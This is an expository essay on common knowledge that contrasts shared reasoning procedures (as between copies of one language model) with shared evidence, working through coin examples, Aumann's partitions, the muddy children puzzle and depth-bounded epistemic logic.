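# Shared reasoning and shared evidence as separate sources of common knowledge

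## Knowing how another agent reasons and knowing what it has seen

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a compact mathematical form in 1976. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to use it to study machines that have to act together.

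It is normally easier to know what another agent will conclude if you know both its reasoning procedure and its evidence. The procedure is the rule that takes the agent from its evidence to its conclusions, answers or actions, and the evidence is whatever it has observed or been told. People are usually unsure of both at once, which makes the two hard to separate. They are easier to separate with copies of a language model. The copies share a procedure because they run on the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns text into further text. But each copy works from its own context, the text that users, operators and tools have given it.

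Suppose A and B are two instances of one model, meaning separate running copies, each with its own context and random sampling. An operator tosses two coins, describes the first to A and the second to B, and tells both about this arrangement and that they run on the same model. Let H be whatever the model concludes from a report of heads, whether that is just the word "heads" or the result of a long calculation. A can find out what B would conclude from heads by working out what follows from heads, so A knows the conditional "if B saw heads, B concludes H". B knows the matching conditional about A. Each also knows that the other knows both conditionals, and so on at every further level, but A doesn't know whether B saw heads.

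A known reasoning procedure gives agents common knowledge of what they would conclude from particular evidence, but not of what evidence they have. A can learn whether B saw heads only from evidence about what B saw.

The opposite gap also exists, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) records an instance of it between two different models. In the game, one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light. The other player, Bob, sees the light and guesses the animal. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, treated "light on" as the natural sign for a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated it as the natural sign for a dog. Alice knew what Bob saw but not how Bob would interpret it.

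### Knowledge as a partition of possible states

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, describes an agent's information by the possibilities the agent cannot tell apart. The coin example has four possible states, HH, HT, TH and TT, with A's coin written first. A sees only the first coin, so A's information divides the states into two cells, {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. B's cells are {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. Such a division is called a partition. An agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact holds throughout the cell containing that state. In HH, A knows that its own coin shows heads, because it does in both HH and HT. A does not know that B's coin shows heads, because it shows tails in HT.

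The definition applies to machines as well as people. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies it to processors in a network. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds at every point, in every possible run, that the processor cannot distinguish from the current one. Halpern and Moses stress that the processor need not be aware of this knowledge or do any computation to obtain it. Saying that a language model "knows" something in this sense therefore implies nothing about its inner life, and an instance may "know" a consequence of its context that it never manages to derive.

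A fact is mutual knowledge of level 1 if everyone knows it, of level 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and of level *n* if "everyone knows" applies *n* times. Suppose both coins have landed heads. A and B each see heads on their own coin, so it is mutual knowledge of level 1 that at least one coin shows heads. But A considers HT possible, and in HT B would see tails and could not rule out TT, so B would not know that at least one coin shows heads. A therefore does not know that B knows this, and the fact is not mutual knowledge of level 2.

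Common knowledge requires every level of knowledge about knowledge, but Aumann's formulation replaces the level-by-level check with one repeated operation. It starts from the actual state, moves to any state that some agent cannot distinguish from it, and repeats from there with either agent. The states reachable in this way form a cell of the finest common coarsening of the two partitions (the "meet"), and a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in that cell. At HH, A cannot rule out HT. At HT, B cannot rule out TT, and at TT, A cannot rule out TH. All four states are therefore reachable, so the meet has a single cell, and no fact that rules out even one combination of faces is common knowledge.

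The conditionals pass this test. "If B saw heads, B concludes H" is true in HH and TH because B concludes H there, and true in HT and TT because B did not see heads. Since it holds in all four states, it is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses make the general point that a fact that is true at every point of a system is common knowledge among all its members, even if none of them can observe anything.

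Distributed knowledge, at the other end of the scale, is what the agents would know if they pooled all their evidence. We find it by intersecting the cells instead of merging them. A's {HH, HT} and B's {HH, TH} have only HH in common, so the two instances together have enough evidence to determine how both coins landed, although neither result is common knowledge. When both coins are heads, the agents' knowledge is as follows:

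| Fact | A knows | B knows | Distributed knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's coin shows heads | yes | no | yes | no |
| B's coin shows heads | no | yes | yes | no |
| At least one coin shows heads | yes | yes | yes | no |
| If B saw heads, B concludes H | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These distinctions disappear when processors' knowledge rests entirely on a memory they all share. Halpern and Moses consider this case, in which any distributed knowledge is already common knowledge. The same would be true of two instances that always read the same context, because their partitions would be identical. The gap in the table exists because the operator gave A and B different text.

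### What the weights fix and what they leave open

The output *y* of an instance can be written as

*y* = *f*(*c*, *ε*)

where *c* is the context, *ε* is the random noise in sampling, and *f* is the function that the weights define. All copies have the same *f*. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, draw the same line when they distinguish the model level, a particular set of weights, from the instance level, a model together with a particular text in its context window. The form is also close to what Halpern and Moses call a protocol: a function from a processor's history to its actions, with the processor's coin tosses counted as part of the history if the protocol is a randomised one.

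Besides habits of inference, *f* includes what the model absorbed in training, such as languages, arithmetic and the dates of battles. Smolin and Wilder expect instances with the same weights to hold similar beliefs for this reason. All of this is the same for A and B, but *f* does not determine its own inputs. No inspection of the weights would reveal that B's coin landed heads, since the weights would be the same if it had landed tails. Random sampling is another source of divergence, because two copies with identical contexts can still write out different reasoning.

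Ignoring noise, the formula implies that A knows B's output exactly when *f* gives the same result for every context A thinks B might have. This is always true if A knows B's context, but it can also be true if A doesn't. Suppose the operator asks both instances whether 17 is prime, and the coin makes no difference to how the model answers. A then knows B's answer without knowing how B's coin landed. So evidence matters to the degree that the conclusion depends on it, and in the earlier coin example the conclusion depends only on the coin.

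In practice, an instance is also limited in how well it can use the *f* it shares. A runs on the weights but cannot look up their outputs. To learn what B would conclude from heads, A has to suppose heads and reason from there, in a context that contains A's own coin and instructions. B would reason from a context that actually contains the report. The idealised model assumes that both reach the same conclusion, which is doubtful for a real model when the wording of the context affects its answer.

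### Being a copy, knowing it, and having it as common knowledge

The four-state model assumes that B runs on the same weights as A in every state, because the operator had said so. Suppose the operator had not, and the model had four more states, with the same coins, in which B is a different model that draws some other conclusion from heads. Nothing in A's context would then distinguish the old states from the new ones. The conditional "if B saw heads, B concludes H" would be false in some states that A cannot rule out, so A would not know it, even if B were in fact a perfect copy and the conditional were therefore true.

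Nor could the weights supply the missing fact. A's *f* is the same function whoever the partner is, so any difference in A's output between the two cases has to enter through *c*. That one's partner is a copy is therefore a piece of evidence, on a par with the face of a coin. Hayler and colleagues had to treat it that way. When they wanted to test whether models could exploit being paired with themselves, they added an instruction to the prompt announcing that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself". (The announcement did not give the models a shared way to read the light.)

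There is little evidence that an instance could recognise a copy by its writing, without the announcement. *Know Thyself? (2025)* tested whether ten models could pick out their own text from that of other models. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* reviews earlier work with mixed results, including some models that did better than chance and a finding that fine-tuning can make models very good at the task. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model? (2026)*, a newer test of 25 open-weight models, found that 13 mark their own messages internally as different, but six of those 13 still do not recognise the messages as theirs. Even passing this last test would not show that A could recognise a copy, because the test concerns a model's own earlier messages in a conversation,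 and a copy's messages would reach A as somebody else's.

Halpern and Moses allow for knowledge that needs no observation, namely information that a designer puts into the processors before they enter the system. If a developer only ever paired copies with copies, "my partner is a copy" would be true at every point of the system, and by the rule above it would be common knowledge even if nothing in the context indicated it. But general-purpose models also exchange messages with people, other companies' models and older versions of themselves, so we must still count states with a different partner as possible.

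Even if A and B each know that the other is a copy, they may still lack common knowledge of it. If the operator tells each instance separately, and neither has any sign that the other has been told, A must allow that B might think A is a stranger. B would then not know what A concludes from heads, so A cannot count on B to predict A, and the shared chain of conditionals breaks at the second level. A better message would state that both instances are receiving it.

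In *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge*, Clark and Marshall (1981) asked how a speaker can take for granted that a stranger knows who George Washington was. They identified two assumptions: that speaker and listener mutually know they belong to the same community, and that everyone in that community knows the fact in question. For example, Ann may know that she and Bob both belong to Stanford University, but until Bob knows that too, and knows that she knows it, he can misunderstand her when she mentions "the church" or "the library". Copies of a language model satisfy the second assumption about as well as any community could, because they learned the same things in training, but they cannot get the first, mutual knowledge that they are copies, from their weights. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, strangers establish that they share a community through introductions,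 by asking probing questions or by noticing an accent. Each of these has a rough counterpart in text that could reach an instance's context.

### Who sees what

The coin example also took as given some evidence about who can observe what, which can be called who-sees-what. A knows that B can see a coin, that the coin is not A's, and that B cannot see A's. Aumann's model appears to assume that such facts are common knowledge, because each agent's partition is the same for everyone who uses the model. He argues that this assumption does not make the model less general, because a full description of a state includes "the manner in which information is imparted" to each person. Any doubt about who sees what can therefore be represented by adding states.

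Whether a fact is common knowledge can depend on which states are on that list. Suppose both coins show heads and the operator openly sends B the report on A's coin as well. B can now tell all four states apart and A's partition is unchanged, so the finest common coarsening is A's partition. Its cell {HH, HT} contains only states in which A's coin shows heads, so this fact is now common knowledge. Next suppose the operator sends B the same report but leaves A unsure whether it was sent. The list grows to eight states, since each pair of faces can occur with or without the extra report. Both A and B still know that A's coin shows heads, but A cannot rule out a state in which B received no report and so does not know this. The fact is therefore no longer common knowledge, even though each instance sees the same coins as before and reasons in the same way.

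Knowing *f* does not help A here, because *f* is the same whether or not the operator sent the second report. Clark and Marshall's account of two people with a candle on the table between them also involves both shared reasoning and shared evidence. To conclude that Bob knows what she knows about the candle, Ann assumes that he is looking at it while she is, that he is paying attention, and that he would draw the same conclusions as she does. A copy could infer the last assumption from knowing that the two share a reasoning procedure, but Ann has to look at Bob to establish the first two, because they concern what he sees.

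Uncertainty about who has seen what can also make a reported conclusion hard to interpret. Aumann imagines two people who start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias and make some private tosses. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 2/3 after one toss that lands heads, and also 2/3 after four tosses with three heads. A listener who hears "2/3" and knows the speaker's method perfectly still cannot tell how much weight to give it without knowing how many tosses the speaker made.

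## The muddy children, with one ingredient removed at a time

Agents who cannot show each other their evidence can sometimes work it out from each other's behaviour. The best-known example is the muddy children puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except its own. Their father tells the assembled group that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and each time they all answer at once. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge. If *k* of them are muddy, everyone answers "no" the first *k* − 1 times, and the muddy children all answer "yes" the *k*th time. When two or more are muddy, every child can already see that at least one is, yet without the father's statement the muddy children would never find out that they are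 muddy.

In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026), van Ditmarsch traces the idea to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. The footnote describes a party game in which two players blacken their fingers and pinch other people's faces, and each victim thinks everyone is laughing at somebody else. The physicist Paul Dirac seems to have taken a version to Japan in 1929, and Maurice Kraitchik printed one about three philosophers with painted faces in 1942. Gamow and Stern's 1958 version has forty unfaithful wives. Barwise (1981) introduced the children, and Halpern and Moses adopted them for their work on distributed systems. In Kraitchik's story one philosopher suddenly stops laughing, and van Ditmarsch asks why the other two, who are just as clever, do not stop too. In the muddy children puzzle, the father's repeated question avoids this problem by fixing when every answer is due.

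### Three children, two of them muddy

Suppose there are three children, Anne, Bill and Cath, and only Anne and Bill are muddy. Three digits describe each possible world, one for each child in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. There are eight possible worlds, and the actual one is 110. A child cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in their own digit. Anne, for example, sees that Bill is muddy and Cath is clean, so she considers both 110 and 010 possible.

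The father's statement is a public announcement because all the children hear it and each observes that the others hear it. The announcement removes the world 000. In 100, Anne sees two clean foreheads and would now answer "yes" at once, as would Bill in 010 and Cath in 001. When everyone answers "no", these three worlds disappear too. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats the children's failure to respond as a further public announcement that none of them knows.

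| After | Worlds left | Anne's possibilities | Bill's | Cath's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children look at each other | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| The father's statement | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| "No" from everyone in round 1 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| "Yes" from Anne and Bill in round 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

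The father's statement removes no possibility that any child considers in the actual world. Its effect appears a round later, when Bill's "no" removes 010 and Anne can conclude that she is muddy. Bill likewise learns from Anne's "no" that he is muddy. Cath learns that she is clean only from their "yes" in round 2, because if she were muddy too, Anne and Bill would each have seen two muddy foreheads and answered "no" again.

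### The proof for any number of children

In general, with *k* muddy children, nobody answers "yes" before round *k*, and in round *k* exactly the muddy children do. The proof is by induction on *k*. If *k* = 1, the muddy child sees no mud, knows from the father that somebody is muddy, and answers "yes" in round 1. Any other child sees one muddy forehead and cannot yet tell whether their own is muddy too.

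Now assume the claim for *k* and suppose that *k* + 1 children are muddy. Each muddy child sees *k* muddy foreheads, so it knows that the total is either *k* or *k* + 1. If the total were *k*, the muddy children it sees would all answer "yes" in round *k*. Before that round, both totals lead to the same answers, so the child cannot distinguish them. When everyone answers "no" in round *k*, the child concludes that the total is *k* + 1 and that it is muddy itself, so it answers "yes" in round *k* + 1. A clean child sees *k* + 1 muddy foreheads, so it expects no "yes" before round *k* + 1 and still cannot tell whether it is muddy when it answers in that round.

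The clean children learn that they are clean as soon as they hear the muddy ones answer "yes". If the father asks whether they know their own state, the clean children can say "yes" in the next round. Van Ditmarsch notes that many accounts leave out this round, and that it does not arise if the father asks only who knows that they are muddy.

In this proof each child uses the claim for *k* to predict what the others will do, so each has to know how the others reason. An answer can be informative even if every child predicted it. If all three children are muddy, each of them sees two muddy foreheads and knows in advance that everyone will answer "no" in round 1. But Anne considers 011 possible, and in 011 Bill would consider 001 possible, where Cath would answer "yes". So until round 1 is over, Anne has to allow that Bill thinks Cath might answer "yes". Afterwards she knows that he has ruled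 out 001.

After *j* rounds of "no", it is common knowledge that at least *j* + 1 children are muddy. *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant?* (2007) formally derives each of these steps, starting from the father's statement.

### Without the announcement

Suppose the father asks his question without first saying that anyone is muddy. The children still reason perfectly and still have common knowledge that they do. All eight worlds are now possible, and each has a counterpart that differs only in Anne's digit, so Anne answers "no" in every world. The same is true of Bill and Cath. Because the children answer "no" whatever the pattern of mud, their answers eliminate no world. All eight worlds remain possible however many times the father asks.

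*Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) starts its formal version of the puzzle with common knowledge that each child knows the state of every other forehead but not of its own. A "no" in round 1 therefore only repeats what is already common knowledge.

When Anne and Bill are both muddy, each knows that at least one of them is muddy, but not that the other knows it. The two model instances whose coins had both landed heads were in the same position. Without the father's statement, Bill would say "no" even if Anne were clean and he saw no mud, so Anne learns nothing from his "no".

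Counting moves between indistinguishable states gives the levels, as in the coin example. Each "knows" allows one move, and here a move changes at most one digit. Starting from a world with *k* ones, *k* − 1 moves always leave at least one muddy child, but *k* moves can reach the world where nobody is muddy. Before the father speaks, "at least one of us is muddy" is therefore mutual knowledge of level *k* − 1 but not of level *k*. Halpern and Moses observe that the muddy children can find out that they are muddy with level *k* but not with level *k* − 1. With forty muddy children, everyone can see at least thirty-nine muddy foreheads, but the fact is mutual knowledge only of level 39, and the muddy children need level 40.

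The father's statement makes the fact common knowledge, which is more than the children need. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) contrasts the children with two generals who must attack at the same moment, for whom no finite level of knowledge about each other's knowledge is enough.

### Telling each child separately

If only one child is muddy, the father could whisper to that child that somebody is muddy. With two or more muddy children, whispering this to each of them is "of no help at all", as Halpern and Moses put it. Anne can already see that Bill is muddy, so the whisper tells her nothing new. Unless she knows that the father also whispered to Bill, she has to allow that Bill might not know that anyone is muddy, and she can conclude nothing from his "no".

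*Reasoning about knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) adds a variant in which every child has secretly hidden a microphone on every other child. The father again speaks to each child alone, but each overhears what he tells the others. This gives them mutual knowledge of level 2, which is enough for two muddy children, as expected from the count above. Anne knows that Bill has heard the father, so she can infer from Bill's "no" that she is muddy. Level 2 is not enough for three muddy children. Anne has heard the father speak to Cath, but she does not know about Bill's microphone, so she does not know that Bill has heard it too.

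Moses, Dolev and Halpern (1986), in *Cheating husbands and other stories*, studied a version of the puzzle in which the announcement is sent by letter. In their story, a queen first tells the wives of her city that at least one husband is unfaithful. Each wife knows about every husband except her own, and must shoot him at midnight on the day she discovers his infidelity. A shot corresponds to "yes" and a quiet night to "no". The queen's daughter later sends the same text in letters that are certain to arrive but may take any length of time. If only one husband is unfaithful, his wife shoots him on the day her letter comes. If there are two or more, nobody ever shoots, because a wife can always explain a quiet night by supposing that another wife's letter is still on its way, even if all the letters happen to arrive at the same moment.

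### Without knowledge of the others' reasoning

In this version, the father again makes his statement openly, but none of the children knows how the others reason. As far as each child knows, any of the others might answer "no" to every question, no matter what they see. Anne, Bill and Cath do in fact all reason perfectly, and Anne and Bill are muddy as before.

Anne must now consider two versions of 010, one where Bill reasons correctly and would have answered "yes" in round 1, and one where he would have said "no" regardless. His actual "no" removes only the first, so Anne still cannot rule out that she is clean. Bill is in the same position with respect to Anne, so neither can answer "yes" in round 2. Later answers won't help, because everyone now expects a "no" in every remaining world. A lone muddy child could still work out that it is muddy, since it doesn't need anyone else's answer.

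Moses and colleagues proved a result of this kind for wives who reason perfectly but might disobey the queen. Disobedience matters here because a reasoning procedure covers actions as well as conclusions. If disobedience is possible, two or more unfaithful husbands are safe, even if every wife in fact obeys. Moses and colleagues also remark that the problem changes substantially if the wives may be imperfect logicians, because each then has to reason about how far the others can reason.

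Wrongly trusting another child's reasoning can be worse than doubting it, because it can lead to a false conclusion. Van Ditmarsch describes a case where only Anne is muddy and she fails to step forward in round 1. Bill and Cath take her for a perfect reasoner, so each concludes that she must have seen another muddy face, and both wrongly step forward in round 2. In another case, Anne and Bill are muddy and Anne steps forward too early, in round 1. Bill wrongly infers that he is clean. Cath sees two muddy faces, so she knows that nobody could have worked out the answer yet and that Anne has made a mistake.

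The process stops altogether only if each child doubts the other's reasoning. Suppose that only Bill's reasoning is in doubt, and that if he isn't reasoning, he just keeps answering "no". Bill can still rely on Anne's reasoning, so after her "no" in round 1 he answers "yes" in round 2. Anne can then tell that he was reasoning all along. Had she been clean, he would have been the only muddy child and would have answered "yes" in round 1, so she learns that she is muddy, one round later than usual.

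Even when the doubt is mutual, the children do not need a guarantee that every child is reliable. In the story of the wives, a later queen solves the problem by announcing that at least one obedient wife has an unfaithful husband. The equivalent for the children is a public statement that at least one muddy child will answer "yes" as soon as it can work out that it is muddy. Anne can then reason that if she were clean, Bill would be the only muddy child, so he would have to be the reliable one and would have answered "yes" in round 1. She can again infer from his "no" that she is muddy, although she still does not know whether he is reliable in the actual situation. Moses and colleagues prove by induction that under such an announcement every obedient wife of an unfaithful husband eventually shoots.

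### Without knowledge of who sees what

The usual solution also fails if the children know exactly how the others reason but not what they can see. Suppose all three wear dark glasses and at most one pair is opaque. Only the wearer can tell whether a pair is opaque, and in fact none is. Everything else is as in the original puzzle, including the father's open statement and the common knowledge that all three reason perfectly.

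Each world now includes the state of the glasses as well as the pattern of mud. There are seven patterns of mud, and for each of them either all the glasses are clear or one of the three pairs is opaque, which makes 28 worlds. In round 1, only a lone muddy child with clear glasses would answer "yes", so a "no" from everyone removes nine worlds and leaves 19. In each of these, no child can tell whether it is muddy. Anne, for example, cannot rule out a world in which she is clean and Bill is muddy but cannot see. All further answers are therefore "no", and the number of worlds stays at 19.

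For Anne's purposes, a Bill who cannot see is as bad as a Bill who cannot reason, because either would say "no" in 010.

It matters here that the children are unsure who can see, not just that somebody may be blind. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of *Reasoning about knowledge*, points out that if everyone knows a child is blind, the model needs no extra worlds, only a change in what that child considers possible. Suppose everyone knows that Bill is blind, and that Anne and Bill are muddy. When all the children answer "no" in round 1, they rule out 100 and 001, where Anne or Cath would have seen two clean foreheads. They do not rule out 010, because Bill would not have known that he was the only muddy child. The "no" answers in round 2 rule out 101, where Anne and Cath would both have known by then. The four worlds left are 010, 110, 011 and 111, and Bill is muddy in all of them,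 so he answers "yes" in round 3.

Anne, who can see, never finds out whether she is muddy. Bill gives the same answers in 010 and 110, and so does Cath, who sees that Bill is muddy in both. An exercise in *Reasoning about knowledge* has a similar solution, in which a blind man works out the colour of his hat from the answers of two men who can see.

Uncertainty about the timing of evidence can also make a "yes" ambiguous. Moses and colleagues give an example in which the queen's undated letters arrive either on the day she sends them or on the next day. Susan knows that Mary's husband is unfaithful. She receives her letter on Monday and hears Mary shoot him on Tuesday night. Mary may have received her letter on Tuesday, known of no other unfaithful husband and shot her own that night. Or she may have received it on Sunday, known that Susan's husband was unfaithful, and shot her own only after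 Susan had let Sunday and Monday pass without shooting him. Susan understands Mary's reasoning in both cases, but she doesn't know which day Mary's letter arrived, so she will never discover the truth about her own husband. A wife who bribes the postman to tell her when the queen sent the letters always learns whether her husband is unfaithful.

### What one, two and three muddy children need

A lone muddy child needs the father's statement and its own view of the others to work out that it is muddy. The others do not have to be able to see, to have heard the father or to be able to reason. With each additional muddy child, the muddy children need one more level of knowledge about each other.

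| Muddy children | Level of "at least one is muddy" before the statement | Level needed | What Anne must know about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 0 (true, but Anne does not know it) | 1 | Nothing |
| Anne and Bill | 1 | 2 | That Bill heard the father, can see her, reasons correctly and answers truthfully |
| Anne, Bill and Cath | 2 | 3 | The same about both Bill and Cath, and that each of them knows it about the other |

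The requirement for three children follows from Anne's argument. She supposes that she is clean and expects Bill and Cath to answer "yes" in round 2. But Bill would answer "yes" only if Cath's "no" in round 1 had told him that he was muddy, and for this he would have to know that Cath had heard the father, could see Bill and was reasoning correctly. If Anne thinks that Bill may doubt any of this, she cannot conclude anything when round 2 passes without a "yes". *Reasoning about knowledge* gives the case of a child who may not have heard the father. Anne cannot tell whether she is muddy if she considers it possible that Bill considers it possible that Cath missed the statement, even if Cath heard it and Bill knows that she did. In general, with *k* muddy children, everyone's hearing, sight, reasoning and truthfulness must be mutual knowledge of level *k* − 1. Most people who hear the puzzle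 assume that these are all common knowledge.

If copies of a language model had common knowledge that they were copies, this would give them the reasoning part of the last column at every level, but not the parts about hearing and sight.

### From an answer back to the evidence

A muddy child reasons backwards from another child's answer to what that child saw. Anne's forehead affects what Bill sees, which affects his answer, and Anne observes only the answer. To work out from it whether her forehead is muddy, she has to know both his reasoning procedure (how he turns what he sees into an answer) and who-sees-what (how what he sees depends on her). In the notation used earlier for model instances, Anne knows *f*, observes Bill's output *y*, and eliminates every context *c* that would have produced a different output. Moses and colleagues likewise conclude from the quiet nights that someone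 who knows how other people's actions depend on what they know can learn by watching what they do.

This works only if the other agent would have behaved differently had it seen something else. An exercise in *A Model for Knowledge* has the father say "Child number 1 has mud on his forehead" instead of his usual statement. If child 1 is Anne, this removes four of the eight worlds, whereas the usual statement removes one. Anne answers "yes" immediately, but she would have done so whatever she saw, so Bill and Cath never find out whether they are muddy. Van Ditmarsch describes a similar failure in which the father makes his usual statement and then empties a bucket of water over Anne. She now knows that she is clean and steps forward in round 1, so Bill, who is muddy, can no longer learn from her whether he is the only one.

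By contrast, the father could make a different statement about the mud and still start the process. Van Ditmarsch (2025) shows that with three children, any public statement that rules out exactly one of the eight worlds lets all of them learn their state. Suppose that only Anne and Bill are muddy, and the father announces that at least one child is clean. Cath sees two muddy foreheads, so she knows that she is clean and answers "yes" in round 1. Only she answers "yes", which could happen only in world 110, so Anne and Bill now know that they are muddy.

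How quickly the children learn also depends on how much their answers reveal about what they see. Under the usual rule, a child says "yes" only once it knows its own state, so forty muddy children need forty rounds. Moses and colleagues found a rule that takes at most three rounds, provided that the wives in their version of the puzzle may also fire into the air. Applied to the children, the rule has each child count the muddy foreheads it sees and signal in round 1 if the number is a multiple of three. With forty muddy children, the muddy ones see 39 and signal, while any clean ones see 40 and do not. In round 2, after such a signal, a child declares itself muddy if its count leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. No child's count does, so in round 3 the children who signalled know that they are muddy. A slightly modified rule works even if no child is muddy, so the father need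 not say that at least one is. But every child must know, before the first signal, which rule the others are following.

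## Partners whose reasoning may stop short

The children in the puzzle have so far either reasoned perfectly or not reasoned at all. Most real reasoners can make some deductions but not others, need time, and after a few levels lose track of what one person knows about another's knowledge. Anyone who wants to learn from such a partner's silence needs some idea of where the partner's reasoning might stop.

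### The not-so-wise man

The three wise men puzzle is similar to the muddy children puzzle. A king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of his three advisers, Ali, Ben and Carl, and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each man can see the other two spots but not his own. The king asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their own spot. Ali says no, Ben says no, and Carl says that his spot is white.

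Carl reasons that if his spot were black, Ben would have known his own colour. Ali's "no" meant that Ali did not see two black spots, so Ben, seeing a black spot on Carl, could have concluded that his own was white. Carl does not use what he sees, so he could give the same answer blindfolded, as long as he knew that the other two could see.

In 1984, the AI researcher Kurt Konolige described a "not-so-wise man" version that ends with Carl replying that he doesn't know his colour either, but would know it if Ben were wiser. Konolige modelled an agent's beliefs as a stock of sentences plus a set of inference rules that could be incomplete. An agent might then believe all the premises of an argument without ever believing its conclusion, and other agents could have beliefs about which rules it lacked.

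Suppose Ben can draw conclusions from what he sees but not from what Ali says. Since he sees a white spot on Ali, he will say "no" whatever the colour of Carl's spot. If Carl knows about this limitation, he learns nothing from Ben's "no" and answers as in Konolige's version. If Carl is unsure whether Ben has this limitation, he can't work out his own colour either. If he wrongly believes Ben is a complete reasoner, he says "white". This is correct, but he would have said the same if his spot were black.

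The same gap in Ali's rules would do no harm, because Ali speaks first and never has to draw a conclusion from anyone else's answer. Carl therefore needs only one conditional, "if my spot were black, Ben would have said 'white'", and whatever supports it. That support includes the facts that Ben can make a particular deduction from Ali's "no" and that Ben knows Ali would have spoken up if he had seen two black spots. Carl doesn't need to know that his partners are perfect reasoners, or even to know most of their rules.

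### Silence from a partner who is still thinking

The king's questions fix when each man has to answer. Without them, a silent man may have failed to reach a conclusion or may still be working towards one. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin developed step logic to represent this difference, and in 1991 she applied it to a version of the wise men puzzle. The three men sit in a row, facing the same way, and each has a black or white card behind him. The man at the back sees both other cards, the man in the middle sees only the front man's, and the front man sees none. They all know that at least one card is white, and each is to announce his colour as soon as he knows it. After a long silence, the front man announces that his card is white.

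In step logic, an agent reasons one step at a time, adding at each step what it can infer directly from its beliefs at the previous step and anything it has just observed. It also knows which step it has reached. Because there is no final set of conclusions, an agent reasoning about another agent has to work out what the other would have concluded by now, rather than what the other's premises imply in the long run.

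Suppose each man needs at most five steps to work out his colour once he has enough information. If the back man saw two black cards, he would speak by step 5. If he is silent after step 5, the middle man can infer that the two cards in front are not both black. The middle man would then speak by step 10 if he saw a black card on the front man. If he is silent too, the front man can infer that his own card is white, but only after step 10.

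If the front man thinks that his partners need only two steps each, he will announce "white" soon after step 4, and he will be wrong whenever his card is black and the middle man is still working. Overestimating the time is safer, since it only delays him. But he also has to know how long the middle man waits before concluding anything from the back man's silence. If the middle man waits twenty steps, his own silence at step 10 is no evidence about the front card.

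Copies of a language model have some advantage here, because each can observe roughly how much text its own deduction takes and expect another copy to need about as much. But a copy can't tell from the weights when the other received the problem, which is the same difficulty the wives had with undated letters.

### A limit on nested knowledge

Even with unlimited time, an agent may be unable to follow long chains such as "Anne knows that Bill knows that Cath knows". Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, give each agent a number, its depth, that limits such chains. "Cath is muddy" contains no "knows" and has depth 0, "Cath knows that she is muddy" has depth 1, and each further "knows" around it adds one. An agent knows a statement if two conditions hold:

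- the statement is true in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and
- the agent's depth is at least the depth of the statement.

Each possible state also specifies the agents' depths of reasoning. Anne may therefore know or not know that Bill has depth at least 2, as with any other fact, and an agent may even be unsure of its own depth. Uncertainty about how far a partner can reason adds states to the model, just as uncertainty about whether a partner received an extra report on a coin does.

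Hearing an announcement uses up depth. If Anne has depth 2 and Cath says "I don't know whether I'm muddy", which has depth 1, Anne has depth 1 left for everything that follows. An agent too shallow for an announcement doesn't take it in, and afterwards cannot tell whether anyone made it. Arthaud and Rinard rejected two simpler rules. Under one, an agent lost all its knowledge when it heard an announcement too deep for it. Under the other, shallow agents could learn conclusions that deeper agents had drawn from an announcement the shallow agents had not understood.

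Arthaud and Rinard then prove two results about a version of the muddy children puzzle in which the children answer one after another. Suppose *k* children are muddy and Anne is one of them.

- Necessary condition: Anne can find out that she is muddy only if she has depth at least *k* − 1 and knows that she does.
- Sufficient condition: Anne can find out if she knows that her depth is at least *k* − 1, and also knows that another muddy child, Bill, knows that his own depth is at least *k* − 2, and that Bill knows the same of a further muddy child with *k* − 3, and so on down to 0.

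With three muddy children, depths of 2 for Anne, 1 for Bill and 0 for Cath are enough, provided that the children know about them as described. Cath first says that she doesn't know, which uses up one unit of Anne's depth and one of Bill's. Bill then says the same, which uses up Anne's last unit. She needs no more, because "I am muddy" is a statement of depth 0. If she had started with depth 1, she could have processed Cath's answer but not Bill's.

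Anne's partners can therefore reason less deeply than she does. Cath only has to be able to recognise that she must be muddy if she sees no mud on anyone else, which requires no thought about what the others know. How deeply each partner must reason depends on their place in the chain. A small gap remains between the necessary and sufficient conditions, since the necessary one concerns only Anne's own depth. In a longer version of the paper, Arthaud and Rinard report a stronger necessary condition that also covers the other children.

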